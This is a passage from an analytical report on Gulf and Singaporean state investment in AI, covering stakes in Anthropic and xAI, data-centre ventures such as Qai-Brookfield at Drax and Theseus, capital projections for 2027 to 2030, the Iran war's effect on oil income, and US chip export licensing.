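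## What do Qatar, Kuwait and Singapore add?

Humain plans to invest only in companies that bring computing or jobs to Saudi Arabia, an openly political condition on state money. Qatar, Kuwait and Singapore also invest state money in AI, but they differ in how much computing they are trying to build at home. Comparing them helps show whether such conditions come from state ownership or from a government's wish for its own chips.

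### Stakes in Anthropic and xAI

Qatar's fund, QIA, has invested in Anthropic in three consecutive funding rounds, according to QIA (2026). Singapore's two state investors, GIC and Temasek, have also invested in the company. GIC manages the country's foreign reserves, and Temasek is a state-owned investment company. The amounts in the table are what Anthropic raised from all investors.

| Round | Raised, $bn | Valuation, $bn | QIA | GIC | Temasek |
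|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13 | 183 | Investor | Investor | No known role |
| February 2026 | 30 | 380 | Investor | Led, with Coatue | Investor |
| May 2026 | 65 | 965 | Investor | Co-lead | Investor |

QIA did not disclose the size of its first stake in Anthropic, according to bne IntelliNews's *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025). It also gave no figure for the third round. In February, Anthropic (2026) named QIA among the significant investors. In May, Anthropic described Temasek and MGX that way but not QIA, so QIA's latest purchase was probably one of the smaller ones.

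The first purchase was the best timed. A stake bought in September 2025 was worth about four and a half times as much by May 2026, after allowing for the new shares Anthropic sold in between.

QIA also joined a $10 billion round for xAI in 2025, at a valuation of $200 billion. Bloomberg's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund's $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025) treats these deals as progress on QIA's promise to invest $500 billion in the United States, a sum nearly as large as the fund. At its 2025 pace of $16.6 billion a year, QIA would need 30 years to keep that promise. The war with Iran has since put Qatar's gas income at risk.

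### Data centres with Blue Owl

In September 2025 QIA agreed to set up a data-centre business with the American investment firm Blue Owl and committed about $1 billion of new equity. The business was to start with more than $3 billion of data centres and serve the largest cloud companies, according to QIA's *Qatar Investment Authority and Blue Owl Capital Enter Agreement* (2025).

The partners call the business a "permanent capital platform", which normally means it has no fixed date for selling its assets and returning the money. Unlike MGX's fund, QIA could therefore keep the buildings for as long as they earn rent.

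QIA's investment added little capacity at the start if the first $3 billion of assets were existing buildings. If the partners had instead spent that $3 billion on construction, it would have paid for 0.2 to 0.4 GW of data centres, excluding chips, based on Kohli and colleagues' estimates.

### Qai's $20 billion venture

QIA's subsidiary Qai is responsible for building computing capacity in Qatar itself. In December 2025 it announced a $20 billion joint venture with the asset manager Brookfield. According to Brookfield (2025), both partners would contribute capital, build a computing centre in Qatar and look for projects in selected foreign markets. If the cost of chips is included, $20 billion would pay for about half a gigawatt of capacity.

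The $20 billion is the announced size of the venture, not money that Qai has paid in. The partners didn't say how they would divide the cost, when they would pay or whether the total includes debt. Brookfield plans to invest through its AI infrastructure fund, which was still seeking $10 billion from investors in February 2026, according to The Star's *Brookfield's new AI unit Radiant valued at $1.3 billion* (2026). Brookfield also counts the venture towards a worldwide programme of up to $100 billion, so adding the two figures would count the venture twice.

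Qai's first deployment in Qatar is modest. In October 2026 it was installing AI chips in an existing data centre owned by MEEZA, a Qatari operator, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). Businesses will be able to use the chips while keeping their data under Qatari law.

Neither company said how many chips were involved. Qai's chief operating officer, Saad Sabah al-Kuwari, said they were the most advanced the building could support, which suggests that its power or cooling limited the choice. Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal* describes a 3.6 MW contract, which gives a sense of MEEZA's usual scale and is less than 2% of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase.

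#### Over 1 GW at Drax

The venture's largest known project is a planned data centre of more than 1 GW in North Yorkshire, England. Drax announced the plans in November 2026 for a site on the estate of Britain's largest power station, which it runs. Its partners are Brookfield and Radiant, Brookfield's AI infrastructure business. Drax says the Brookfield-Qai venture "will provide backing". The Peninsula's *Qai builds strong global AI partnerships through major UK data centre project* (2026) presents the project to Qatari readers as an expansion of Qai's presence in Britain.

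| Phase | Capacity | Timing | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 100 MW | From early 2028 | National grid |
| 2 | About 500 MW | 2028 to 2031 | Drax's own generators |
| 3 | More than 1 GW | After 2031 | Not settled |

Brookfield estimates that the whole project could cost more than £20 billion ($26.8 billion) including chips, with £2.5 billion for the first phase (Stan, 2026, *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain's largest power station*). The first phase would cost about $3.4 billion for 100 MW, more than twice what the buildings alone should cost, so that figure must include most of the chips. The £20 billion looks low for the full gigawatt, which would cost about £31 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's figure. Tenants may be expected to bring some of their own equipment.

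None of this money is firmly committed yet. The first phase still needs planning permission, grid approval, a tenant and a final investment decision from each partner, according to Drax's *Enabling the UK's digital future*. Radiant will look for anchor tenants before construction starts.

The second phase also depends on the British government. Drax burns wood pellets under a subsidy contract that runs from April 2027 to March 2031 and requires it to ask permission before sending up to 500 MW to a data centre. Officials will weigh the request against consumers' costs and energy security.

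If the first phase goes ahead, it will use about a sixth of the venture's announced $20 billion, but Qai's share of that isn't public. There is no public record of the venture spending money on the computing centre in Qatar. The partners put Qatar first in their announcement, but the first project with a price and an opening date is a campus in Yorkshire, which is out of range of Iranian missiles.

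#### Chips for Qatar

Qatar may soon be able to build much more at home. *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (iFynx, December 2026) reported that the country can import up to 300,000 AI chips through 2028. Qai would get 100,000 and data centres run by American companies would get 200,000. These figures need confirmation, because iFynx is a software agency and notes that the US government has not published all the details.

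If the chips drew as much power as Nvidia's GB300s, Qai's 100,000 would need about 200 MW of computing capacity, and all 300,000 would need nearly 600 MW. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, building and equipping Qai's 200 MW would cost about $9 billion, which the venture could afford if its partners supplied the full $20 billion. Qai would then need customers for far more computing than it can have installed at MEEZA.

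### Kuwait's money without a national AI company

Kuwait's fund, KIA, has taken a simpler approach as an anchor investor in the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), which bought Aligned alongside MGX. Its money is pooled with that of other investors, and outsiders can't see how much KIA contributed.

Global SWF's figures attribute roughly $6 billion of AI and digital investment to KIA in 2025. Global SWF counted PIF's purchase of Electronic Arts before PIF had paid, so it may have done the same with KIA's part in Aligned. If Aligned accounted for most of the $6 billion, Kuwait would have supplied up to half of the roughly $12 billion of equity that AIP's intended borrowing implies. This is only a guess, but KIA could be paying for as much American infrastructure as a better-known investor.

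KIA has no known counterpart to Qai or Humain, so its job is much easier. A passive investor chooses a manager, provides money when asked and receives a share of the profits. It doesn't need permission to import chips, or engineers to run them, or tenants willing to work in the Gulf. If demand for AI falls, it can decline to join the next fund, while Qai would still own chips that lose value every month.

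Kuwait gets less in return if AI becomes as important as its backers expect. Investing in AIP gives Kuwait no claim on the computing inside Aligned's buildings, which belongs to the tenants, so Kuwaiti companies would have to wait like anyone else if capacity ran short. The investment also creates few skilled jobs in Kuwait.

### Singapore and Theseus

GIC has gone further than KIA by building for a named AI developer. On 10 August 2026 GIC, Anthropic and Macquarie Asset Management, part of Australia's Macquarie Group, announced Theseus Infrastructure. Theseus will develop and operate data centres designed for Anthropic and lease them to the company under long-term agreements, according to Macquarie (2026). The partners will choose the sites together, starting in the United States.

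GIC and Macquarie-managed funds will own Theseus and supply most of the equity for each project. The partners haven't said who will supply the rest, how much they will borrow or who will buy the chips. They also gave no budget, capacity, sites or opening dates (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres*). If lenders provided 70% of the cost, each $1 billion of equity would support 0.24 to 0.42 GW of data-centre buildings, excluding chips.

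The main attraction for Anthropic is that other investors pay during the years when a campus earns nothing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company has kept about $117 billion from its stock market listing and the accompanying private share sale. But *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that its filing for the listing showed $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. At Epoch AI's American rate, that $417 billion would pay for roughly 5 GW for ten years. Anthropic could not pay for so much capacity in advance, even with the money from the listing.

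Renting to Anthropic concentrates GIC's risk, because GIC has also invested in the company in at least three rounds. If Anthropic ran into trouble, GIC's shares in it would lose value just as the company struggled to pay rent. Abu Dhabi has the same problem with OpenAI. A data centre in the United States should be easier to let to another tenant than one in Abu Dhabi, where Washington limits who can use the campus, though a building designed for one tenant may need expensive changes.

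Theseus also makes it more plausible that Gulf purchases of existing data centres indirectly pay for the construction of new ones. Macquarie returned to developing new sites by announcing Theseus less than three weeks after it completed the sale of Aligned, a $40 billion data-centre company. However, Macquarie had owned Aligned through two of its infrastructure funds (Macquarie, 2025), and the money for Theseus may come from different ones.

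### Does state ownership bring political terms?

These state-owned investors visibly ask for something besides a financial return in few of their deals. The clearest examples are in Qatar, where the government is supporting Qai's venture with Brookfield partly to develop skills and a supply chain at home. Qatar Development Bank, another state body, bought a stake in the Spanish AI company Multiverse Computing, which is making Doha its regional headquarters, according to Qatar Living's *Qatar Development Bank invests in AI unicorn Multiverse Computing* (2026).

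| Investment | Local data centres | Chip access | Local jobs or skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| QIA in Anthropic, xAI and the Blue Owl venture | None visible | None visible | None visible |
| Qai and Brookfield in Qatar | Yes | Needed for the project | Yes |
| Qai and Brookfield at Drax | None visible | None visible | None visible for Qatar |
| Qatar Development Bank in Multiverse | None visible | None visible | Regional headquarters |
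| KIA in AIP | None visible | None visible | None visible |
| GIC in Theseus | None visible | None visible | None visible for Singapore |
| Temasek in Anthropic and AIP | None visible | None visible | None visible |

The most useful comparison is within Qatar. QIA bought Anthropic shares on what look like ordinary terms, while its own subsidiary wants a computing centre in Qatar. Because the state owns both, state ownership can't explain the difference. Kuwait supports the same conclusion, since it is also a Gulf monarchy with a very large fund and has made no visible requests. Theseus will create thousands of construction jobs, but in American towns, where Anthropic has promised to cover any rise in consumers' electricity prices caused by its sites.

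A government's desire for chips at home therefore explains the pattern better than state ownership does, but it doesn't explain all of it. The Multiverse deal brought Qatar an office, not a data centre. Humain will also accept jobs in Saudi Arabia instead of computing capacity. The more general cause seems to be a government's plan to build an industry at home, and chips are the hardest part to get. State ownership matters because it lets the government use its investments to serve that plan.

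There are only a few cases, and private contracts may contain unpublished terms. KIA and Temasek also invest in AIP alongside others, so they have less power to make demands than a sole backer would.

A more serious difficulty is that an investment can earn goodwill without any written condition. QIA's shares in Anthropic and xAI count towards its $500 billion promise to the United States, and Qatar also needs American permission to import chips. No public evidence shows that Qatar's investments helped it get the reported 300,000 chips. But a government that wants both American goodwill and chips would have good reason to keep investing in American AI companies, even if it asks them for nothing.

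## How much capital can the Gulf supply by 2030?

On mid-range assumptions about oil income, the war with Iran and the funds' willingness to invest in technology, Gulf state investors could put roughly $146 billion into AI between 2027 and 2030. About $58 billion of that would pay for new data centres and chips. With ordinary borrowing, that would be enough to build 4 to 5 GW of computing capacity. The estimate ranges from less than 1 GW on pessimistic assumptions to more than 10 GW on optimistic ones.

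### Why total assets overstate the answer

The largest funds of Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE own about $5 trillion, according to Semafor's *War or peace, Gulf wealth funds keep investing*. That would pay for more than 120 GW of AI computing at Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt, but nearly all of the money is already invested.

Some of the funds' assets would be very hard to sell to buy chips. Global SWF attributes roughly $4.3 trillion to the six main Abu Dhabi, Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti funds. PIF and L'imad hold about $1.2 trillion of that, mostly at home. AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* lists AD Ports and the national railway among L'imad's holdings. PIF put about $199 billion into domestic projects in the four years to 2025, or 70% of its total investment, according to the CFA Institute. That is about $50 billion a year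 at home and only about $21 billion a year abroad.

ADIA and KIA own about half of the $4.3 trillion. Most of their money is in foreign markets, and AGSI notes that ADIA has almost nothing invested in the UAE. Their shares and bonds are easier to sell than infrastructure such as railways, but the governments would also rely on these savings in a crisis. The IMF counts the Gulf's financial reserves among the buffers that have protected the region during the war, and warns that a long crisis could deplete them, according to Arab News' *IMF identifies 6 buffers helping Gulf economies withstand oil shocks* (2026).

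ADIA may still become a larger source of money for AI. It has raised its target for private equity from 12–17% of the fund to as much as 20% (Warner, 2026, *The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority ups hedge fund stakes*). The three-point rise in the upper limit gives it room to invest about $34 billion more in private equity, though across all industries.

That leaves Mubadala and QIA, which together have just under $1 trillion. They are the two large funds that most often buy stakes in foreign technology companies, and they also have other businesses to support.

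### How much the funds invest in a year

Annual investment is a better starting point than total assets. State investors worldwide spent a record $278 billion in 2025, according to Global SWF (2026), and the seven largest Gulf funds accounted for $119 billion of it. Gulf News reports a Gulf total of $126 billion but also gives the Gulf's share as 43%, which fits $119 billion better. With either figure, the funds invested less than 3% of their assets.

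The $119 billion is too high in some ways and too low in others. It includes the $28.8 billion purchase of Electronic Arts, without which the total would be about $90 billion. But it excludes MGX, which is not one of the seven funds, and seems to miss much of PIF's domestic construction spending, since PIF's recorded deals other than Electronic Arts came to only about $7 billion.

A fund's investments in any year can draw on five sources of money, and the recorded total doesn't separate them.

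Gulf governments built their funds with new state income, meaning the oil and gas revenue left after they cover their own spending. Most have little or none to spare in 2026.

Returns on existing investments are much larger. A 5% return on $5 trillion would be $250 billion a year, more than twice what the seven funds invested in 2025. But much of any year's return comes from rising market prices, and a fund can spend those gains only by selling assets. Governments short of oil income may also want the dividends for their budgets.

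Asset sales also provide cash, and Global SWF says they are becoming more important as the funds mature. It adds that the buyers are often groups that include other state investors. A sale from one Gulf fund to another does not increase the total amount the region can spend on AI.

Outside investors have already put money into MGX, and G42 may also take outside investment. G42 has held preliminary talks with American companies about selling them a majority stake, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Hancock. Such a sale would help pay for data centres in Abu Dhabi, but with American rather than Gulf money.

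Borrowing has become less attractive. ICAEW's *Economic Insight Middle East* forecasts that Gulf interest rates will stay high, with cuts delayed until 2028, because the region's central banks follow the US Federal Reserve.

Together these sources could support much more than $119 billion a year. The limits are what else the governments want to do with the money and how quickly they can turn investments into cash without selling at a bad price.

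### What share goes to AI?

Nobody outside the funds knows well how much they invest in AI, and the published figures differ enormously. The broadest figures combine AI with digitalisation. On that measure, Gulf News reports that Mubadala invested $12.9 billion in 2025, KIA $6 billion and QIA $4 billion. Their total of $22.9 billion is 19% of what the seven funds invested that year.

Global SWF's own summary of its report puts investment in AI alone far lower, at $21 billion from all state-owned investors worldwide over six years, an average of $3.5 billion a year. That figure probably covers AI companies and leaves out most data centres, which investors usually class as property or infrastructure.

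Even the broad figures may cover more than one year. The Times Kuwait, reporting on the same Global SWF study, gives KIA's total as $9 billion over five years, with $6 billion for digital investments and $3 billion for AI. If that is correct, the $6 billion isn't what KIA invested in AI in 2025, and KIA is much less likely to have supplied half the equity for Aligned. The amounts for Mubadala and QIA could have the same problem.

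AI's share of the funds' spending has probably risen since 2025. Gulf funds took part in funding rounds for Anthropic and xAI in the first half of 2026, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026). A share of 20% is a reasonable middle assumption for the years to 2030. At that share, AI alone would take as much of the funds' spending as AI and digitalisation together appeared to take in 2025.

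### How the war changed oil and gas income

The war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Iran attacked its Arab neighbours and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Gulf. About 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed through the strait, roughly a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, according to Prokerala's *IMF sees Gulf economies shrink in 2026 as Hormuz closure bites* (2026).

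Oil prices almost doubled in the early months of the war, but by October they had settled at 20% to 40% above their pre-war level. In April the IMF's main scenario put the average price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark, at $82 a barrel for 2026, according to its *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026). In August the research firm BMI updated its forecast to an average of $84, according to Arab News' *MENA fiscal deficit forecast to narrow to 4.3% in 2027* (2026).

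Higher prices help only countries that can still ship their oil. If the price rises by 20%, a country earns less than before once its export volume falls by more than 17%. If the price rises by 40%, that threshold is 29%. Saudi Arabia and the UAE kept much of their trade because they have pipelines to ports outside the Strait of Hormuz. Kuwait's oil and Qatar's liquefied gas normally leave through the strait.

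The table gives the IMF's October growth forecasts, as reported by Prokerala, and the size of each economy in 2027 that they imply. The last column gives the break-even oil price, at which a government's budget balances, using rounded IMF estimates for 2025 from before the war.

| Country | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 | Economy in 2027 compared with 2025 | Break-even oil price, $ a barrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
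| Saudi Arabia | –3.3% | 7.9% | 4% larger | About 90 |
| UAE | –3.9% | 7.7% | 3% larger | About 50 |
| Qatar | –15.6% | 18.8% | About the same | About 45 |
| Kuwait | –16.7% | 17.1% | 2% smaller | About 80 |

At $84 a barrel, all of these governments except Saudi Arabia's would balance their budgets if export volumes were normal, but they aren't. A country that can sell only half its usual exports needs nearly double the usual price to break even, so Qatar's low break-even price gave it little protection in 2026. The Saudi break-even figure is also understated, because it excludes PIF's domestic spending.

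The forecasts for 2027 depend on when the strait reopens. The IMF assumes that it will start to reopen in March 2027 and that conditions will be close to normal by October, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026). Even if the IMF is right, Kuwait and Qatar will have lost a good part of their 2027 income. The IMF has already been too optimistic once. In April it expected the Gulf economies to grow by 2% in 2026, and it now expects them to shrink by 4.8%, according to Salman's *From war shock to comeback* (2026).

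In peacetime, the problem would be lower oil prices. The IMF expects oil to ease towards $70 a barrel by 2031, about $20 below Saudi Arabia's pre-war break-even. If Saudi Arabia exported 6 million barrels a day, the gap would be around $44 billion a year, more than the total value of the deals Global SWF recorded for PIF in 2025. The Saudi government may therefore need some of PIF's money by the end of the decade. Abu Dhabi would still have a surplus at $70, so the UAE should have new money for AI by then.

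### The funds kept investing

So far the war has barely reduced the funds' total spending. Gulf funds invested $53.9 billion in the first half of 2026, almost half of it in the United States. Global SWF expects $136 billion for the full year (Martin, 2026, *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war*). To reach that, they would have to invest $82 billion in the second half, about 50% more than in the first.

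Global SWF's $136 billion forecast for 2026 can't be compared directly with its $119 billion total for 2025. It called the 2025 total a record, yet it says 2026 would be the second-busiest year on record. The newer figures probably cover more funds or include deals added later.

Large purchases also take months to negotiate, so some of the spending in 2026 reflects decisions made before the war. The war's effect on new decisions may not appear until 2027.

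QIA is the exception, having invested about $2 billion less per quarter since the war began, according to Global SWF figures cited in *No slowdown in Gulf sovereign investments amid Iran war* on the promotional site Invest with Abu Dhabi. That would be a cut of about half from its 2025 average. The drop is consistent with the oil and gas figures, since Qatar's economy is among the worst hit.

PIF is also holding back, but mainly for other reasons. In April its governor announced that international investments would fall from 30% of the total to 20%. Patterson's *Disappearing Gulf Capital*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes this as more a structural change than a reaction to the war, and AGSI agrees that PIF was rethinking its portfolio before the war. If the new target applies to everything PIF owns, it would hold about $90 billion less abroad. Saudi Arabia has also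 withdrawn a $200 million gift to New York's Metropolitan Opera and will stop funding the LIV golf league after this year's season.

PIF could invest a smaller share of its money abroad without cutting its funding for AI, since Humain counts as domestic. But Humain will compete for domestic funding with Saudi factories, housing and defence, and PIF has told its companies to ask the state for less money.

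Repairs will also take some of the region's money. Rystad Energy, a research firm that Patterson cites, estimated in April that fixing damaged energy facilities would cost more than $25 billion, about a fifth of what the seven funds invested in 2025. That estimate excludes repairs to other buildings and spending on new weapons. Some Gulf governments have reportedly discussed emergency supplies of dollars with the US Treasury. Countries with trillions of dollars in assets would not need such help if they could sell those assets quickly and at little cost.

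### Three cases for 2027 to 2030

If MGX's Fund I put its whole $49 billion into data-centre projects as equity and lenders supplied 70% of the cost, it would support $163 billion of assets, or about 4 GW at $41 billion per gigawatt. If half the fund bought shares in AI developers instead, the other half would support about 2 GW. At a more cautious $50 billion per gigawatt, these figures would fall to 3.3 GW and 1.6 GW.

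Developers may also spend some of the money they raise from new shares on chips, so the lower figure is a minimum for what the fund supports. The full-fund version relies on $114 billion of debt, and each extra percentage point of interest on that debt would cost $1.1 billion a year.

The same method works for the region as a whole.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment by the seven largest funds, $bn a year | 90 | 120 | 150 |
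| Share of that going to AI | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Investment by MGX, $bn a year | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Investment by other state-linked companies, $bn a year | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Share of all AI money that pays for new data centres and chips | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of project costs that lenders supply | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Cost of capacity including chips, $bn per GW | 41 | 41 | 41 |

The low case uses the funds' 2025 investment, excluding Electronic Arts, and assumes that the strait stays mostly closed through 2027. Governments would then draw on the funds, and lenders would be more cautious about the Gulf. In the middle case, the funds keep investing about as much as in 2025, and MGX spends at the top of its intended range. The high case requires a quick recovery in exports, continued enthusiasm for AI shares and a second MGX fund.

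The figure for other state-linked companies is the least certain because Humain and G42 publish so little. Its middle value is close to what Aramco would pay Humain if it repeated its 2026 payment every year.

The share of capital that goes to new construction is a judgement based on the deals so far. Most of the large deals were purchases of existing companies or of shares in AI developers, so the middle case assumes that only 40% goes to new construction.

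| Result for 2027 to 2030 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital for AI, $bn | 60 | 146 | 260 |
| Part that pays for new data centres and chips, $bn | 15 | 58 | 130 |
| Value of those projects including debt, $bn | 30 | 195 | 433 |
| Capacity, GW | 0.7 | 4.7 | 10.6 |

The $146 billion includes some money from outside the Gulf. MGX accounts for $40 billion of it, and if half of that came from foreign pension funds and other outsiders, the Gulf's contribution would fall to $126 billion. The total could also double-count any money that Mubadala puts into MGX.

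Lenders affect the result more than the funds' size does. If lenders supplied 50% of project costs instead of 70%, capacity in the middle case would drop from 4.7 GW to 2.8 GW. Halving the share of the funds' money that goes to AI would reduce it to 3.2 GW. Lenders' willingness to trust a campus's tenant may therefore affect Gulf-backed capacity as much as fund managers' decisions do.

The capacity figures also assume that the projects buy their own chips. If tenants supplied the chips instead, the $195 billion in the middle case would pay for the buildings, cooling and power for 15 GW of capacity, but the tenants would have to spend more than $400 billion on equipment.

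#### Enough for the plans at home?

Together, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's lower target of 1.9 GW would cost about $116 billion. If debt financed 70% of that, they would need $35 billion of equity. Gulf capital in the middle case could cover this equity and leave about $23 billion for new construction in the United States, France and elsewhere.

It couldn't cover everything the two countries have announced. Building all 5 GW of the planned Emirati data centres and Humain's 1.9 GW would cost around $268 billion, of which 30%, or $80 billion, would be equity. Lenders may want the owners to put in a larger share because of the risk of attack and because Humain has few firm leases. If they asked for half, the equity would rise to $134 billion, slightly more than the high case provides for construction everywhere.

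Domestic plans and promises to the United States draw on the same money. If the Gulf states stick to their domestic targets, they will have little left for new American campuses unless they sell other assets or bring in more outside investors.

### The trillion-dollar pledges of 2025

The Gulf's promises to the United States are far larger than any of these cases. The UAE pledged $1.4 trillion in March 2025. During President Trump's visit to the region in May, the White House announced a Saudi commitment of $600 billion and an agreement with Qatar to "generate an economic exchange" worth at least $1.2 trillion. The Saudi crown prince raised his country's commitment to almost $1 trillion in November.

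The table compares these sums with what each country's large funds invested worldwide in 2025. The investment figures come from Global SWF, as reported in EnterpriseAM's *PIF takes the sovereign investor crown*. The comparisons with economic output use rounded pre-war figures.

| Country | Pledge | Average per year | Funds' investment in 2025 | Pledge compared with economic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
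| UAE | $1.4tn over ten years | $140bn | $56.5bn (Mubadala, ADIA and ADQ) | A quarter of output every year |
| Saudi Arabia | $600bn over four years, later almost $1tn | $150bn to $250bn | $36.2bn (PIF) | An eighth to a fifth of output every year, if the period is still four years |
| Qatar | $1.2tn, with no published deadline | Unknown | $16.6bn (QIA) | More than five years of output |

The UAE's pledge is the most credible of the three, but the country's funds alone still look unable to meet it. State investors worldwide put an average of 47% of their investment into the United States in 2025. At that share, the three Abu Dhabi funds would have invested about $27 billion there. Adding $10 billion from MGX would bring the total to $37 billion, roughly a quarter of the pledge's yearly average.

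To meet its pledge, Saudi Arabia would have to invest in one country several times the value of the Public Investment Fund's recorded deals, while the fund is cutting the share of its money that it invests abroad. The Qatar Investment Authority would need more than 70 years at its 2025 pace to fulfill Qatar's pledge, even if it invested nowhere else.

Private companies can contribute too, and the pledges cover much more than investment, including purchases from American manufacturers that don't fund data centres. The Saudi package included about $142 billion of arms purchases, and Qatar's included an order from its national airline for up to 210 Boeing aircraft.

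Existing holdings can also make a pledge look closer to completion. At a forum in New York in November 2026, the UAE highlighted $1 trillion of investments in the United States (Fitzgerald, 2026, *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum*). Most of that must predate the pledge, because all the big Gulf funds together have invested much less than $1 trillion worldwide since March 2025. A fund could also sell one American company, buy another and announce the purchase as new investment.

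The pledges are therefore of little use for forecasting how much computing the Gulf will finance. They may be better evidence of what Gulf governments want from Washington. A government that has publicly promised to invest a huge sum in the United States has a reason to choose an American deal over a similar one elsewhere, even if nobody expects it to invest the full amount.

### Who depends on Gulf money?

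Gulf capital is small relative to the spending of the largest American technology companies. The middle case averages $36.5 billion a year, less than 5% of the $800 billion or more that Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five biggest spenders to invest in 2026, and the high case is about 8%. If the companies' spending keeps growing, the Gulf's share will be even smaller.

Patterson thinks a withdrawal would still hurt. Technology companies would have to borrow more when investors are already worried about the companies' debts, and no other state investor is both as large and as willing. Japan, Norway and Singapore either have less to invest or invest differently.

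Since Patterson wrote, Anthropic has raised $81.3 billion by listing on the stock market, more than half of the Gulf capital projected over four years in the middle case. Stock market investors can evidently provide the best-known developers with more capital than any state fund has. But they could lose interest quickly, and Gulf funds would then be among the few investors still able to invest very large sums.

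Companies with big building plans and little cash need Gulf money more than cash-rich ones do. They include OpenAI, whose own sites lenders refused to finance, and developers such as Crusoe and Aligned. A developer that lost a Gulf investor could face delays to a campus or lose the site to a competitor.

Humain and G42 depend most on Gulf state money. Neither could have begun building on its present scale without it, and Humain still has no large outside investor. Gulf capital therefore probably has more effect on where some data centres go, and on which of the weaker borrowers can build them, than on how much AI computing the world has in 2030.

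## What does Washington ask for in return for chips?

Gulf investors can put advanced chips in a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh only if the US government allows it. Since 2023 Washington has used that power to ask Gulf buyers to drop Chinese suppliers, control who uses the chips and invest in the United States. More recently it has pressed G42 to become an American company. In July 2026 it stopped requiring licences for a short list of recipients in the UAE, but buyers in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait still need them.

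### The first licences and G42's break with Huawei

In August 2023 Nvidia told investors that it now needed licences to sell some of its A100 and H100 chips to certain customers, including some in Middle Eastern countries, according to Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips to some countries*. That October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made this a general requirement. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended chip controls aimed at China to countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. These included Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2023). The UAE was also covered, as it was then in D:4, a group for countries that raise concerns about missile technology.

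American officials feared that chips sold to the Gulf would be diverted to Chinese users. BIS's stated policy was normally to approve Gulf applications, unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. But the Biden administration slowed Gulf approvals considerably (The Star, *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, 2025), which gave Washington leverage in negotiations.

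G42 made the first big concession. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would stop buying hardware from Huawei, the blacklisted Chinese company that had supplied some of its servers, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 followed in April 2024. Microsoft (2024) said a binding agreement behind the deal gave assurances to the US and UAE governments. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists the agreement's subjects as cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

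The US government was not formally a party to the deal, which the embassy calls an intergovernmental agreement, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026) reports that Microsoft was responsible for much of the checking and gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. Microsoft was therefore inspecting a company it partly owned and hoped to sell cloud services to.

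G42 also gave up its shares in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, but Abu Dhabi kept a financial interest in them. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* says the shares went to another investment vehicle controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon. A July 2024 Bloomberg report, cited in Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, identifies the new manager as Lunate, an Abu Dhabi firm that later discussed investing in MGX.

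### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide system for rationing AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025) describes its three tiers. Close allies faced no limits, and countries such as China and Russia faced very strict ones. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were among some 150 countries in between, which faced caps on chip imports. Companies could get around a national cap by making security commitments.

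AI developers and cloud companies objected that the caps would push middle-tier countries towards Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule, days before companies had to comply.

But Gulf buyers still needed licences under the 2023 rule. They had lost a published route to large numbers of chips, and each government had to negotiate its own terms. BIS also didn't fully remove the diffusion rule from its regulations. More than a year later, the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement that BIS chose to enforce only for the D groups.

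### The May 2025 framework

President Trump and the UAE announced their AI agreement on 15 May 2025, three days after his administration gave notice that it would withdraw the diffusion rule. In the very short published text, the U.S. Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, Washington agreed to support the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which had to meet American security standards. The two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and a working group would monitor progress.

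According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to America's, including protections against diversion, and to invest in American data centres to match those it builds at home.

Neither government's announcement gave a number of chips. Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* attributes the widely quoted figure of 500,000 a year to unnamed sources. TechInformed reported that the arrangement would run at least through 2027 and perhaps to 2030. G42 was to get a fifth of the chips, with most of the rest going to American cloud companies operating in the UAE.

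A gigawatt of computing needs roughly 500,000 chips, according to *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026). The reported quota would therefore fill Stargate UAE in one year and the whole planned campus in five. G42's share, 100,000 chips a year, would be enough for the 200 MW first phase of Stargate UAE.

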